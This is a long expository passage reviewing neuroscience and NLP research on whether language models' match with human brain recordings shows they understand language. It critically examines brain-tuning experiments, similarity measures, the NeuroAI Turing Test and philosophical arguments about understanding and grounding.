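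The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a philosophical debate about what justifies biologists' choice of organisms and how one organism can represent another. A mouse is informative about people partly because the two species share ancestors and much of their anatomy. A language model has no such connection to the brain. It seems relevant mainly because it produces language similar to people's and predicts brain activity, and the word-length case shows how misleading successful prediction can be. Trott cautions more generally, in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, that models are "not the thing itself".

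Researchers had for years discussed using the brain to explain language models alongside the reverse. The new proposal looks like a reversal only because Toneva and Wehbe wanted to use the brain to explain the model. Oota, Gupta and Toneva mentioned both aims in the same discussion. They described language models as model organisms for neuroscience, and hoped their method would eventually also help researchers interpret models with brain signals. In principle, researchers could use whichever system they understand better in a given respect to help explain the other.

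This arrangement can easily become circular. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "social" because it predicts activity in the temporoparietal junction, and then concludes that the region processes social information because a social feature predicts its activity. The second step adds no evidence. Lepori and colleagues avoided this because they had two independent sources. They labelled the features by looking at text, and the evidence for the region's role in thinking about other people came from experiments that didn't involve language models. Either the features' label or the region's could have been wrong, so their agreement is evidence for both. The word-length case worked for the same reason, since researchers already knew what the auditory cortex does.

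If researchers can already tell from text what a feature stands for, they don't need brain recordings to interpret it. They can still use the recordings to learn whether a human listener represents the same thing, which is useful but isn't what Toneva and Wehbe set out to do. Their original purpose, using the brain to interpret models, applies to features that nobody can label. If such a feature reliably predicted activity in a region whose function is well understood, researchers could use that function to guess what the feature represents. They could then test the guess by choosing new text or by changing the feature and observing the model's output. Lepori and colleagues note that some of their features remain opaque, so researchers could try this approach on those.

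## Whether brain alignment matters to what a model can do

A layer can share information with the brain that the model never uses. If all the shared information were unused, brain alignment would show what a layer contains but not what the model can do. Aw and Toneva, however, took better alignment as a sign of deeper understanding, and Toneva and Wehbe's change to BERT's attention was an early attempt to link the two. If brain activity does reflect what understanding requires, weakening a model's alignment with the brain should make the model worse at language, and strengthening the alignment should make it better.

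Using the brain to interpret a layer requires only that the two share information, so it doesn't depend on either prediction being true. But if the predictions fail, a high brain score can't count as evidence that a model understands what it reads.

### Training a model to match the brain less well

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva trained language models to become worse at predicting brain activity while staying just as good at predicting words. They used the small versions of BERT and GPT-2, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The brain data were the Harry Potter fMRI recordings of eight readers and a larger set in which six people read 11 stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling programme.

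Each model had two output steps, or *heads*, during this training. One predicted words in the usual way, and the other predicted the reader's brain activity. The total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

L = 0.1 × L_words + 10 × L_brain

L_words is the usual penalty for predicting words badly. L_brain is the average of −r² over the voxels, where *r* is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, so it falls as the brain prediction improves.

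Reducing this loss in the ordinary way would strengthen the match with the brain. Merlin and Toneva weakened it by *gradient reversal*. The gradient of a loss shows how the loss would change if each setting changed slightly, and ordinary training moves every setting in the direction that reduces the loss. Here, the brain head's weights *w* moved in that direction, but the model's own settings θ moved in the opposite direction as far as the brain was concerned:

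w ← w − η × 10 × ∂L_brain/∂w

θ ← θ − η × (0.1 × ∂L_words/∂θ − 10 × ∂L_brain/∂θ)

η is the size of each step. The head keeps looking for information about brain activity in the model's representations, and the model keeps changing its representations so that the head can't find it. The word-prediction term discourages changes that would harm the model's predictions of the text. Squaring the correlation matters too. Without the square, the model could push *r* towards −1, but a prediction that is always exactly wrong contains as much information as one that is always right.

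To check whether the model had merely learned to make one particular head fail, the researchers fitted a new ridge regression on the model's last layer and tested it on a held-out part of the text. The match was usually much weaker, especially in language regions.

For the control, they trained another copy of each model in the same way, including the gradient reversal, but put the brain images in a random order. They call this copy *brain-preserving* and the other *brain-misaligned*. Both copies saw the same text and went through the same adversarial training, so neither factor can explain a difference between them.

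The intervention didn't work on every participant's recordings, so Merlin and Toneva compared the two copies' abilities only where the misaligned copy matched the brain significantly less well and word prediction didn't differ significantly. With BERT and the Harry Potter data, six of the eight readers met both conditions. Leaving out the failures is reasonable, since a model that still matches the brain can't show what happens when the match is gone. But finding no significant difference in word prediction doesn't prove that the two copies predicted words equally well.

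### More than 200 tests of language

The researchers tested the models by probing their representations with Holmes, a benchmark of more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse. Its tasks include judging whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is correct and identifying the role of "into the air" in the sentence.

The researchers ran each probe six times with different random starting points and data orders. A model won a dataset only if its average score was significantly higher than the other model's. Each of the four held-out parts of the text had its own pair of models, and they averaged the wins over these pairs. For example, if the brain-preserving copy won a dataset in three of the four pairs, its win score for that reader and dataset was 0.75.

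| Model and recordings | Readers with a significantly weaker match | Overall difference in wins | Areas with significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | 7 | p < 0.001 | All five |
| BERT, Moth | 6 | p < 0.01 | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | 7 | p = 0.055 | None |
| GPT-2, Moth | 3 | Not consistent | None |
| Llama, Harry Potter | 7 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama, Moth | 8 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, morphology |

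(The 8 in the last row must be a mistake somewhere, because the paper describes only six Moth readers.)

Across all six combinations, the brain-misaligned models won significantly less often on average. They also won less often on average in each of the five areas, but none of those differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The claim that misalignment harms semantics and syntax most therefore depends on the separate results for BERT and Llama.

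The evidence is weakest for GPT-2. With the Moth recordings, the match fell significantly for only three readers, so that experiment provides little evidence either way. With the Harry Potter recordings, the match fell for seven readers, about as many as for the other models, but the harm to GPT-2's performance was not quite significant and was not clear in any single area.

Counting wins also hides the size of the differences. If the probe gives steady results, a model that is 0.3 points better on a dataset gets the same credit as one that is 10 points better. The six runs differ only in the probe, so the significance test doesn't account for chance differences in how the models were trained. Two copies of BERT trained the same way but with different random seeds might also "significantly" beat each other on some datasets. Averaging over held-out parts and readers helps with this, but it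 doesn't show the size of the effect.

### What "necessary" would require

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is "necessary to maintain linguistic competence". Their experiment shows something weaker.

Suppose that one direction in a layer's representations encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Readers' brains also register this, so the direction helps predict their brain activity. Gradient reversal therefore removes it, and a probe for subject number then does worse. This can happen whether or not the model resembles a brain. The model has lost linguistic information that both the brain and the probe use, and the researchers could have caused the same harm without brain recordings by removing the information that predicts grammatical labels.

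The control doesn't exclude this explanation. Brain images in a random order have no consistent relationship with the text for the reversed gradient to remove. The control copy therefore probably lost much less information about language, even though it went through the same procedure. A stricter test would reverse the gradient for a different target that the text predicts equally well, such as another network's representations. If removing brain-related information did more harm than removing an equal amount of information about that target, the brain-related information would be especially important.

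Using probes also limits the conclusion, because a probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. The comparison includes only pairs that did not differ significantly at predicting words, the task the models actually performed. Some of the match with the brain was therefore unnecessary for predicting the words of those stories. It may have been unnecessary for other tasks too, but results on Holmes can't establish this, because removing information from a representation tends to harm probes of that representation whether or not the model was using the information. The regression also measured the match only at the last layer. Earlier layers usually match the brain better, and they may have kept much of what the last layer lost.

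The experiment is more useful as evidence about what information the models and the brain share. Removing the match with brain activity affected BERT's and Llama's results on tests of meaning and grammatical agreement. It should have had little effect if the models predicted brain activity only from a word's position and the rate at which words arrive. So some of the information that predicts brain activity is closely tied to information about language, as someone interpreting a layer would hope.

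### Training models to match the brain better

Seven years earlier, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) had tried the opposite intervention, now called *brain-tuning*. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, they trained BERT to predict recordings of people reading the Harry Potter chapter. The tuned model predicted held-out fMRI data better than an unchanged BERT with a newly fitted linear layer, mostly in language areas. A model tuned on one reader also improved predictions for the others, so it hadn't learned only what was specific to one brain. But Schwartz and colleagues didn't claim that tuning improved BERT's performance on other language tasks, only that it did no harm.

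Merlin and Toneva also made brain-tuned versions of their three models by leaving out the gradient reversal. These beat the brain-preserving copies in all six combinations of model and recordings. That comparison favours the brain-tuned versions, though, because they had not been through adversarial training and the brain-preserving copies had. The original models are a better baseline, and the brain-tuned versions won significantly more often than the originals in four of the six combinations.

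It is doubtful that better brain alignment caused the improvement. With GPT-2 and the Harry Potter data, brain-tuning raised alignment significantly above the control for only two of the eight readers, yet the tuned models' advantage on the language tests was significant (p < 0.001). Unless those two readers account for nearly all of that advantage, something else in the training must have helped.

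The clearest gains come from speech models. Oota and colleagues found that these models match language regions mostly because of simple properties of the sound, so they have more to learn about meaning than text models do. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three speech models (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound) on fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom heard 27 stories, or 6.4 hours of speech. They tuned a separate copy of each model for every listener, using 24 stories for training, two to decide when to stop training and one for testing.

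Tuning raised alignment with language regions by about 30 percent for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. In all three models, it made this alignment depend less on simple sound features. The tuned models also did better on five of six tasks, including recognising words and choosing the action that a spoken command calls for. They did not do better at recognising emotions, which depends a lot on tone of voice.

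Moussa and colleagues ran unusually good controls:

- **Brain images from the wrong parts of the stories** made the models worse.
- **More training on the sound of the stories**, without brain data, left performance on the tasks about the same.
- **The representations of a larger speech model**, used as the target in place of brain activity, gave smaller gains on most tasks.
- **The representations of a text model**, GPT-2 or Llama 2, improved two tasks, the same two on which brain-tuning helped most. On both of them, Llama 2 was a slightly better target than the brain.

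The first two controls are good evidence that the models learned something useful from the brain recordings. The last control suggests that the brain is less special as a source, because the models could learn the same thing at least as well from another language model.

It's also debatable whether the lesson was about meaning. One of the two tasks is to list the speech sounds in a clip. The other is to tell which of three sets a sentence came from: one designed to bring out dialects, one to cover the sounds of English compactly, or one of more varied sentences. Moussa and colleagues regard these tasks as semantic largely because training on text models helps with them. But text models also capture spelling and common phrases, either of which could help.

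Whisper's results fit poorly with the idea that brain alignment produces ability. Tuning substantially improved its performance on the tasks without significantly increasing its alignment with language regions. The improvement may have come from reduced dependence on sound features, in which case the overall brain score was the wrong measure.

The gains were also smaller in larger models, and they increased with the amount of brain data. In *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data*, Freteault, Le Clei and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with SoundNet, a sound-recognition network with only about 2.5 million parameters. They tuned it on fMRI recordings of six people watching three seasons of *Friends*, and it improved most on tasks with little training data. Brain recordings seem to help most when a network has had little else to learn from.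 Nobody has shown that they help the far larger language models now in use.

### How large the gains are for text models

Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-informed Fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in Language Models*, tuned text models on recordings of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese. After tuning, the models better predicted about 70 percent of the voxels that respond to meaning. When tuned and tested in the same language, an English BERT improved on seven of nine English tasks and a Chinese BERT improved on six of seven Chinese tasks. A multilingual model improved on eight of the English tasks and all seven Chinese tasks. Tuning on recordings of bilingual people worked better than tuning on recordings of monolingual people on six of seven tasks. The researchers attribute this to meanings that the two languages share in a bilingual brain.

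These counts sound impressive, but an earlier, shorter paper on the same project gives the actual scores. Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025), in *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, tuned an English BERT and a Chinese BERT on data from six people. The last two columns below come from their published scores, which are mostly percentages:

| Language of tuning | Language of tasks | Reported as equal or better | Actually better | Average change in points |
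|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | +0.1 |
| Chinese | English | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.0 |
| English | Chinese | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | −0.3 |

Some of the reported improvements are ties, and on average the gains did not transfer to the other language. The largest gain was 2.4 points, on a test of whether English sentences are grammatical. The short paper has no control with shuffled brain images, so even the result in the first row may come from seven stories' worth of extra training rather than from the brain data. It also reports that tuning left the models' prediction of brain activity roughly unchanged, so a better match can't explain these gains. The later paper used more models and found better alignment, but its count of improved tasks doesn't show whether the gains were larger.

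The LessWrong post *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs* describes an inconclusive attempt to improve models' moral reasoning with fMRI data. Models without any tuning had slightly higher brain scores than the tuned ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### Similarity without the brain

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) tested how much of an improved match depends on the brain data. Rahbar trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on the 627 sentences of the passage dataset. The training objective combined predicting words with making each model's sixth layer more similar to readers' fMRI responses.

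The measure of similarity was *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Like representational similarity analysis, it asks whether two systems arrange the same sentences in the same way. If *H* holds the model's representations and *B* the brain responses, with one row per sentence and every column shifted to average zero, then

CKA = ‖HᵀB‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size. Before training, Rahbar reduced the brain responses to 128 numbers per sentence.

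Some copies of the model trained without a similarity target, and others trained to resemble the real responses, the same responses shuffled among the sentences, or random noise. Rahbar then compared them all with the *real* responses and tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which a model should find the grammatical one more probable. These are the results for the smallest model, averaged over 20 training runs:

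| Training target | Similarity to real fMRI responses | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 74.1% |
| Real responses | 0.34 | 74.5% |
| Shuffled responses | 0.31 | 74.2% |
| Noise | 0.31 | 73.6% |

Nearly all of the rise from 0.10 to 0.34 happens without any real brain data. For comparison, two halves of the group of readers reach only 0.54 with each other. The part of the rise that depends on the brain is small but reliably above zero, at about 0.03 in this model and 0.06 to 0.07 in the larger two.

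The gain of 0.48 points on BLiMP, before rounding, was not significant, and neither of the larger models improved significantly. Making the similarity term ten times stronger raised the score to 0.38, and BLiMP accuracy was 73.8 percent.

Rahbar noticed that shuffled brain responses have a similarity of 0.204 to the real ones, with no model involved. That is almost exactly 128/627, the number of components divided by the number of sentences, and the same rule held for 32, 64 and 256 components. The rule also suggests why noise works so well as a target. It holds this closely only if all the components vary by about the same amount, and such a target places the sentences at roughly equal distances from one another. A model can then raise its score by spreading its sentences out evenly. By the formula above, a model that did this perfectly would score about √(128/627), or 0.45, without any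 information about the brain.

This is a serious problem for similarity scores of this kind, but not for brain scores based on predicting new recordings. A regression fitted to shuffled brain images can't learn anything that helps it predict responses to new text, so its score should be close to zero. Rahbar also measured similarity on the training sentences, whereas Merlin and Toneva, like Moussa and colleagues, measured alignment on text or speech held out from training.

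### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rahbar calculated that the data are compatible with a true effect on BLiMP of −0.4 to +1.4 points in the smallest model, a range that includes the average gain of 0.6 points in the bilingual study's best case. The bilingual study counted the tasks that improved and reported a benefit, while Rahbar measured the size of the effect and found none distinguishable from chance. Both may have observed the same small improvement, or there may be no improvement.

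The two studies' training also differed in how much it could teach the models about the brain. Moussa and colleagues had brain recordings of each listener hearing hours of natural speech, and their models had to predict the activity of individual voxels. Rahbar used 627 written sentences, responses pooled over readers, and a similarity measure that rewards even spacing. These models received so little information about the brain that the experiment can't rule out a benefit from more. Rahbar accepts this, and says the result puts a tighter limit on how useful this training method can be than on how useful brain information can be in general.

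The results may also depend on how ability is tested. Holmes and most of the tests for speech models use probes, whose scores improve when information becomes easier to extract from a representation. BLiMP uses the probabilities that the model assigns to sentences. If training made grammatical information easier to find in layer 6 without changing how later layers use it, BLiMP scores would not change. An experiment could separate these explanations by tuning one model on hours of story data, with both shuffled recordings and a text model's representations as controls, and then testing it with probes and BLiMP.

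Brain-tuning probably helps small speech models. For text models, the evidence that it helps is weak, and any benefit seems small.

### From better language to a better match

The link can also be tested in the other direction, by changing a model's abilities and measuring its brain alignment afterwards. Aw and Toneva found that training models to summarise books raised their brain alignment without using any brain data. The gain was larger for characters' names than for the other story features they examined, which is plausible for models that had learned to follow who does what in a long book.

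This avoids a weakness of brain-tuning, where researchers train a model on the quantity they want to study. But it shows only that one kind of training improves both summaries and alignment. If the training taught the models to keep track of characters, and readers' brains do that too, alignment would rise as a by-product. In that case, raising alignment by some other means might not improve the summaries.

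*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) instead removed abilities from six multilingual models by setting small sets of parameters to zero. Some sets mattered in every language, and others mainly in one. The researchers then used the damaged models to predict fMRI recordings of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French listening to a story. Removing the parameters that matter in every language lowered the average correlation with brain activity by 60 percent. Removing those for a single language mainly weakened the predictions for its native speakers.

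The second result is more informative. Any serious damage could disrupt a model's representations and lower its brain scores everywhere, but general damage wouldn't lower them specifically for speakers of one language. The parameters a model needs for French therefore seem to produce much of the information it shares with French listeners.

However, a model that gets better at language tasks doesn't always match the brain better. In Gauthier and Levy's experiment, training BERT on standard language tasks made its representations harder to predict from brain activity. Summarizing a novel may require more of what a reader's brain does during a story than those tasks do. If so, brain alignment would be a sign that a model represents particular kinds of information, such as who the characters are, but a poor measure of its overall capability.

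## Whether the brain is the right standard

Toneva and Wehbe chose the brain as a reference because they considered it the only system known to understand language. But the comparison doesn't require the brain to be the only such system. One agreed case of understanding is enough to compare a model with, just as one trusted thermometer is enough to check a new one.

The brain is the only system that everyone agrees understands language. Brain recordings are noisy and expensive, so if there were similar agreement about a more accessible system, researchers would study that instead. Toneva (2026) points out in *Improving Large Language Models as Model Organisms of Language* that language has no clear counterpart in other animals, so they can't fill this role. Language models are the remaining candidate, but experts disagree about whether they understand language.

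### Whether models understand

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", letting them use their own definition of understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) reports that of 480 respondents, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asked philosophers and computer scientists whether models *know* things. Among philosophers, 11 percent said yes and 54 percent said no, while among computer scientists, 34 percent said yes and 31 percent said no. Both surveys are older than the models now in use, so opinion may have shifted, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the field "deeply divided".

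The sceptical case goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which can't work unless some of the symbols connect to something outside language. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that current models have the same problem, because they work on text that already means something to people and have no contact with the world it describes. If that is right, only the brain understands language, and no match with it could show that a text-only model does too. A sceptic can still use brain recordings to find out what information a layer contains, but should reject Aw and Toneva's use of them as evidence of deeper understanding.

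Piantadosi and Hill defend an opposing view, that meaning comes from the relationships between a system's internal states and doesn't require direct contact with the world. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) doesn't settle that question, but it surveys evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings and concludes that they do more than memorise and repeat common patterns. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the brain may well not be the only case, though it is still an agreed one. Their view would also make representational similarity analysis more relevant than regression, because that analysis directly compares the relationships between states.

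Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the word has no agreed definition, and that a model may understand on some accounts but not on those that require a satisfactory internal model of the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes similar variety in the meaning of *grounding*, the link between symbols and what they stand for, which might involve the senses, communication with others, or only relations among representations. An attentive human reader has understanding and grounding on all these accounts, which makes people a safe choice of reference. It also makes a match between a model and a reader ambiguous, since the model could have one of these kinds of understanding or grounding and lack the rest.

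### Other routes to the same ability

A system might understand language using representations quite unlike ours. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models show how strong inferential abilities can arise from language alone, whereas people surely learn many abstractions, such as objects, agents and causes, without language. Two systems that learn so differently could hold the same knowledge in different forms.

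By Guest and Martin's reasoning, a poor match with the brain therefore counts against the claim that a model does what the brain does. To conclude that the model doesn't understand, we would also have to assume that understanding requires doing what the brain does, which is the point in dispute. The theory that capable systems converge on similar representations would support that assumption, but Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, point out that brains and computers work under very different constraints. Nobody knows whether a capable system without the brain's constraints would settle on the same representations.

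The usual reply is that the brain is a standard of human-likeness, not of understanding in general. Feather and colleagues openly accept this. They regard a model as less brain-like if it does better than people at a task, because its performance would distinguish it from a person.

Human-likeness matters to some interpreters, such as a neuroscientist who uses a model to study people, or someone who wants to know whether a model reading witness statements keeps track of who believed what, as a human reader would. But it is of little use to someone who wants to know how a model multiplies two large numbers, or why it gave a wrong answer. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives a small example of what the comparison leaves out. Models learn to predict newline characters, which mark the end of a line of text and are not part of ordinary human linguistic ability.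 A person listening to a story doesn't use them, so recordings of that person's brain can't help anyone interpret that part of the model. As models become better at things people can't do, more of what they compute will have no human counterpart.

### Explaining one unknown by another

The brain may be a poor guide even for measuring how human-like a model is, because scientists understand so little of it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes a researcher who complains that the field still has no general theory of the brain after more than a hundred years. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* argues that, for language, researchers currently have no criterion for distinguishing a true correspondence of mechanisms from a superficial correlation.

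But interpreters only need to know what one region does, which doesn't require a theory of the whole brain. *What does it mean to understand language?* gives three conditions for treating activity in a region as good evidence of a particular mental process: the region should be specific to that process, researchers should locate it separately in each person, and language should raise its activity above the resting level. For example, the fusiform face area responds selectively to faces, so if it became active while someone read a description of a face, that would be strong evidence that the reader had pictured one.

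The same conditions can apply to a layer that predicts a brain region's activity. They are strict, but several regions meet the first one. For example, part of the right temporoparietal junction responds when people think about someone's beliefs, and the parahippocampal place area responds to scenes. Researchers established what these regions respond to without using language models, and they studied responses to scenes and faces mostly with pictures, so the reasoning isn't circular.

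The brain regions that scientists understand best often have the weakest evidence of a role in language. According to the paper, the evidence is clear only for the regions involved in thinking about minds. Nobody knows whether the face area responds to written descriptions, and if it doesn't, we can't learn anything about a layer from its failure to predict the area's activity.

The reply is much weaker for regions that combine information over long stretches of text. Toneva and Wehbe's group 2 overlaps with the default network. More recent work that examined people individually found that this network is two adjacent networks, one for thinking about minds and another that seems to handle places. The paper recommends revisiting the earlier findings. A layer that seemed in 2019 to contain "long-range context" might turn out to contain information about where the scene takes place, even though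 the model has not changed.

### Which part of the brain

Most studies use the language network as the standard, although it may support only a shallow kind of understanding. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, and people with severe damage to it can still think and reason about the world. *What does it mean to understand language?* compares the network to early language models such as GPT-2. On this view, even if GPT-2 closely matches the language network, both have only a shallow understanding of what they process.

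AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested how this match develops during training. They measured eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points each over about 300 billion training tokens. They compared only 128 units from each model with five sets of brain recordings, holding out whole stories or topics for evaluation. They chose the units with the same kind of test that locates the language network in people.

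For the first 128 million tokens, the match stayed at about its level before training. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the way through training, and stayed roughly level. The models' scores on BLiMP and a similar benchmark, which test knowledge of linguistic rules, also levelled off early. Their scores on six tests of world knowledge and of social, physical and common-sense reasoning kept rising. Across training, the match followed the linguistic scores significantly more closely than the world knowledge and reasoning scores.

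The same thing happened with behaviour. Early in training, models that matched the brain better were also better at predicting words and accounting for how long 180 people took to read each word. These relationships faded after about 2 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the models as outgrowing the language network.

The timing is clear, but it doesn't establish that grammar explains the match between the models and the language network. Anything that a model learns early and then stops improving at, such as the meanings of common words, would follow the brain score just as well. The choice of units may also contribute. The researchers compared the parts of the model that respond most to language with the parts of the brain that do the same, so knowledge that a model keeps elsewhere had little chance of affecting the result. Still, the plateau is a serious problem for anyone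 who treats a match with the language network as a sign of understanding, because a Pythia model reaches its best score long before it has learned most of what it will know about the world.

#### What the models miss

In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences where a language model predicts brain activity worst. They used MEG recordings of eight people reading one Harry Potter chapter, four people reading another, and one person listening to six stories. They used regression to predict the brain's response to each word from layer 7 of GPT-2 XL, which received that word and the 19 before it. They then gave GPT-3 samples from the 100 worst-predicted and the 100 best-predicted sentences and had it propose differences between the two sets.

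The best-supported descriptions for the Harry Potter text were about social and emotional life and physical interaction with the surroundings. The listening data gave similar descriptions. Ten people then compared pairs of sentences in 1,400 trials, and their judgements broadly supported the top descriptions over the bottom ones (p = 0.024).

These are two of the areas in which deep understanding is supposed to depend on regions outside the language network, so the result makes sense. But the measure of error leaves room for a simpler explanation. For each word, the researchers calculated

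error = average of (predicted − recorded)²

over the sensors that the model could predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dull word produces a response of 1.0 and the model predicts 0.8, while a frightening word produces 3.0 and the model predicts 2.4. The model gets 80 percent of the response in both cases, but the errors are 0.04 and 0.36. If emotional sentences provoke stronger reactions, they could end up among the worst-predicted even if the model represents them as well as any others.

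A second experiment makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. Zhou and colleagues further trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on questions about people's feelings and another on questions about everyday practical tasks. Each copy predicted brain activity better than the original for most of the first 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The copy trained on feelings improved more on social words between 200 and 275 milliseconds, and the copy trained on practical tasks improved more on physical words between 150 and 225. A difference in the strength of the responses wouldn't explain why each copy improved more on the words that matched its training. So GPT-2 XL probably lacked information that readers' brains contain. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the finding may not hold for much more capable models.

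#### Six specialised models and six brain systems

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) abandoned the idea of a single standard in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They made six "experts", specialised in sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and in reasoning, from each of three models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B). They used two methods: instructing the model to focus on the subject, and training it further on suitable text. They tested the experts on fMRI recordings of 62 people from three datasets, 49 of whom had listened to *The Little Prince*.

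For the two story datasets, the brain regions came from Neurosynth, a database that combines published brain-imaging studies to show which places they report as active when they mention a term such as "social". For the third, the researchers assigned five known brain networks to five of the subjects. They then ranked the experts by how well each predicted a region relative to the rest of the brain, and calculated

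displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

With six experts, the average rank would be 3.5 by chance. If the matching experts came 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 1st, 3rd and 3rd in their own regions (invented ranks), their average would be 2 and the displacement 1.5. (With five networks, chance is 3.0.)

Displacement was above zero in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. These are the results for all 62 people together. The last two columns show how much better the matching expert predicted its own region than the other experts did, as a difference in correlation.

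| | Displacement, instructions | Displacement, training | Gain in correlation, instructions | Gain in correlation, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| Phi-4 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |

The controls are good. Experts in zebra stripes and typewriter restoration did not produce a comparable pattern, and neither did models trained on pirate English. In most cases, six copies trained on the same mixture of all six subjects did not produce one either. Giving LLaMA only a list of words from each subject worked less well than giving it the full instruction, but for Qwen the word list worked as well or better on both story datasets.

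However, the gains are tiny, at around a thousandth of a correlation point. Specialising LLaMA left its average score over the whole brain nearly unchanged, so someone who looked only at that average would have missed the effect.

The most interesting result for interpretation comes from the spatial experts. Those that received instructions matched the spatial regions well above chance on average, while those that received further training were exactly at chance. Without the brain recordings, the researchers would have missed this difference, because both kinds of spatial expert seemed well specialised in the usual tests of behaviour. The recordings don't explain the difference, though. The trained experts may have learned to write about places without representing space as listeners do, or they may hold the same information in a form that the regression can't use.

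The regions themselves are also approximate, because Neurosynth maps combine many people and many experiments.

### Another person's brain as the yardstick

Whichever region researchers choose, they have to decide how close a match is close enough. Feather and colleagues propose that a model should resemble a person's brain as closely as another person's brain does. Their *NeuroAI Turing Test* works roughly as follows:

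1. Choose a measure of how different two systems are, such as one based on regression or on representational similarity analysis, and correct it for noise.
2. Apply it to every pair of people.
3. Apply it to the model and each person.
4. Compare the two sets of differences. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the sets and the model's differences aren't systematically larger.

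They also want the model to behave like a person.

This is a better target than perfect prediction because people's brains differ, and a model that fails to predict one person's peculiarities is no less human for it. It also gives a different meaning to the between-person scores that many studies use as noise ceilings. Maier and colleagues found that these scores are too low to be a limit on prediction, but they measure how alike two people are, which is what the test requires.

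The test is easy to pass with poor data, though. If researchers have recordings of three people and use a measure that gives the same result in both directions, they have three differences between people and three between the model and a person. Even if all three of the model's differences are larger, that is one of 20 equally likely arrangements, so a rank test can't produce a one-sided p-value below 0.05. No model, however unlike a brain, could fail the significance test at that level. Only the further requirement, that the model's differences not be systematically larger, could rule a model out. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the test too lenient, and they recommend collecting better data and testing with several measures.

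They count the language areas among those where models still fall short of another brain, but that depends on the measure. Aw and Toneva predicted each of their eight Harry Potter readers from each of the other seven. In the matching test with 20 scans, predictions from another reader's brain matched the right passage 61 percent of the time on average, and predictions from their story-trained models did so 60 percent of the time. The paper reports this as 98 percent of the ceiling. Since guessing gives 50 percent, it is fairer to say the models gained about 10 of the 11 points available above chance. Models from 2022 were already almost as good as another reader, mainly because one reader's recordings predict another's so poorly.

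Models can even predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain does. Feather and colleagues suggest that a model may resemble an average brain more than any individual one, much as the average of many people's guesses is often better than a single guess. Such a model need not represent language the way any particular person does.

A model and a second person may also each predict a tenth of the variation in someone's brain activity, but not the same tenth. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) therefore uses one framework to compare which components of the brain response each can recover. This would be more useful to an interpreter than a pass-or-fail result, because it could show what a model lacks that another person has.

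### Whose brains, and doing what

"The brain" in these studies usually means the brains of a few people reading or listening to a story. Some of the best recordings come from three listeners, and Zhou and colleagues' listening data come from one. Recording a few people for many hours helps researchers fit good regressions, but they can't tell from so few people how much a result would vary in the wider population.

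People also vary in how much they take in. *What does it mean to understand language?* suggests that how deeply someone processes a text may depend on interest, alertness, knowledge of the subject and ability to form mental images. Someone half-listening in a scanner may process a story superficially. This weakens the premise that brain recordings contain the meaning of what people read. Being able to understand a text doesn't guarantee that someone did, so researchers need to check, for example by asking questions about the story afterwards. This only partly solves the problem, because there is no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood.

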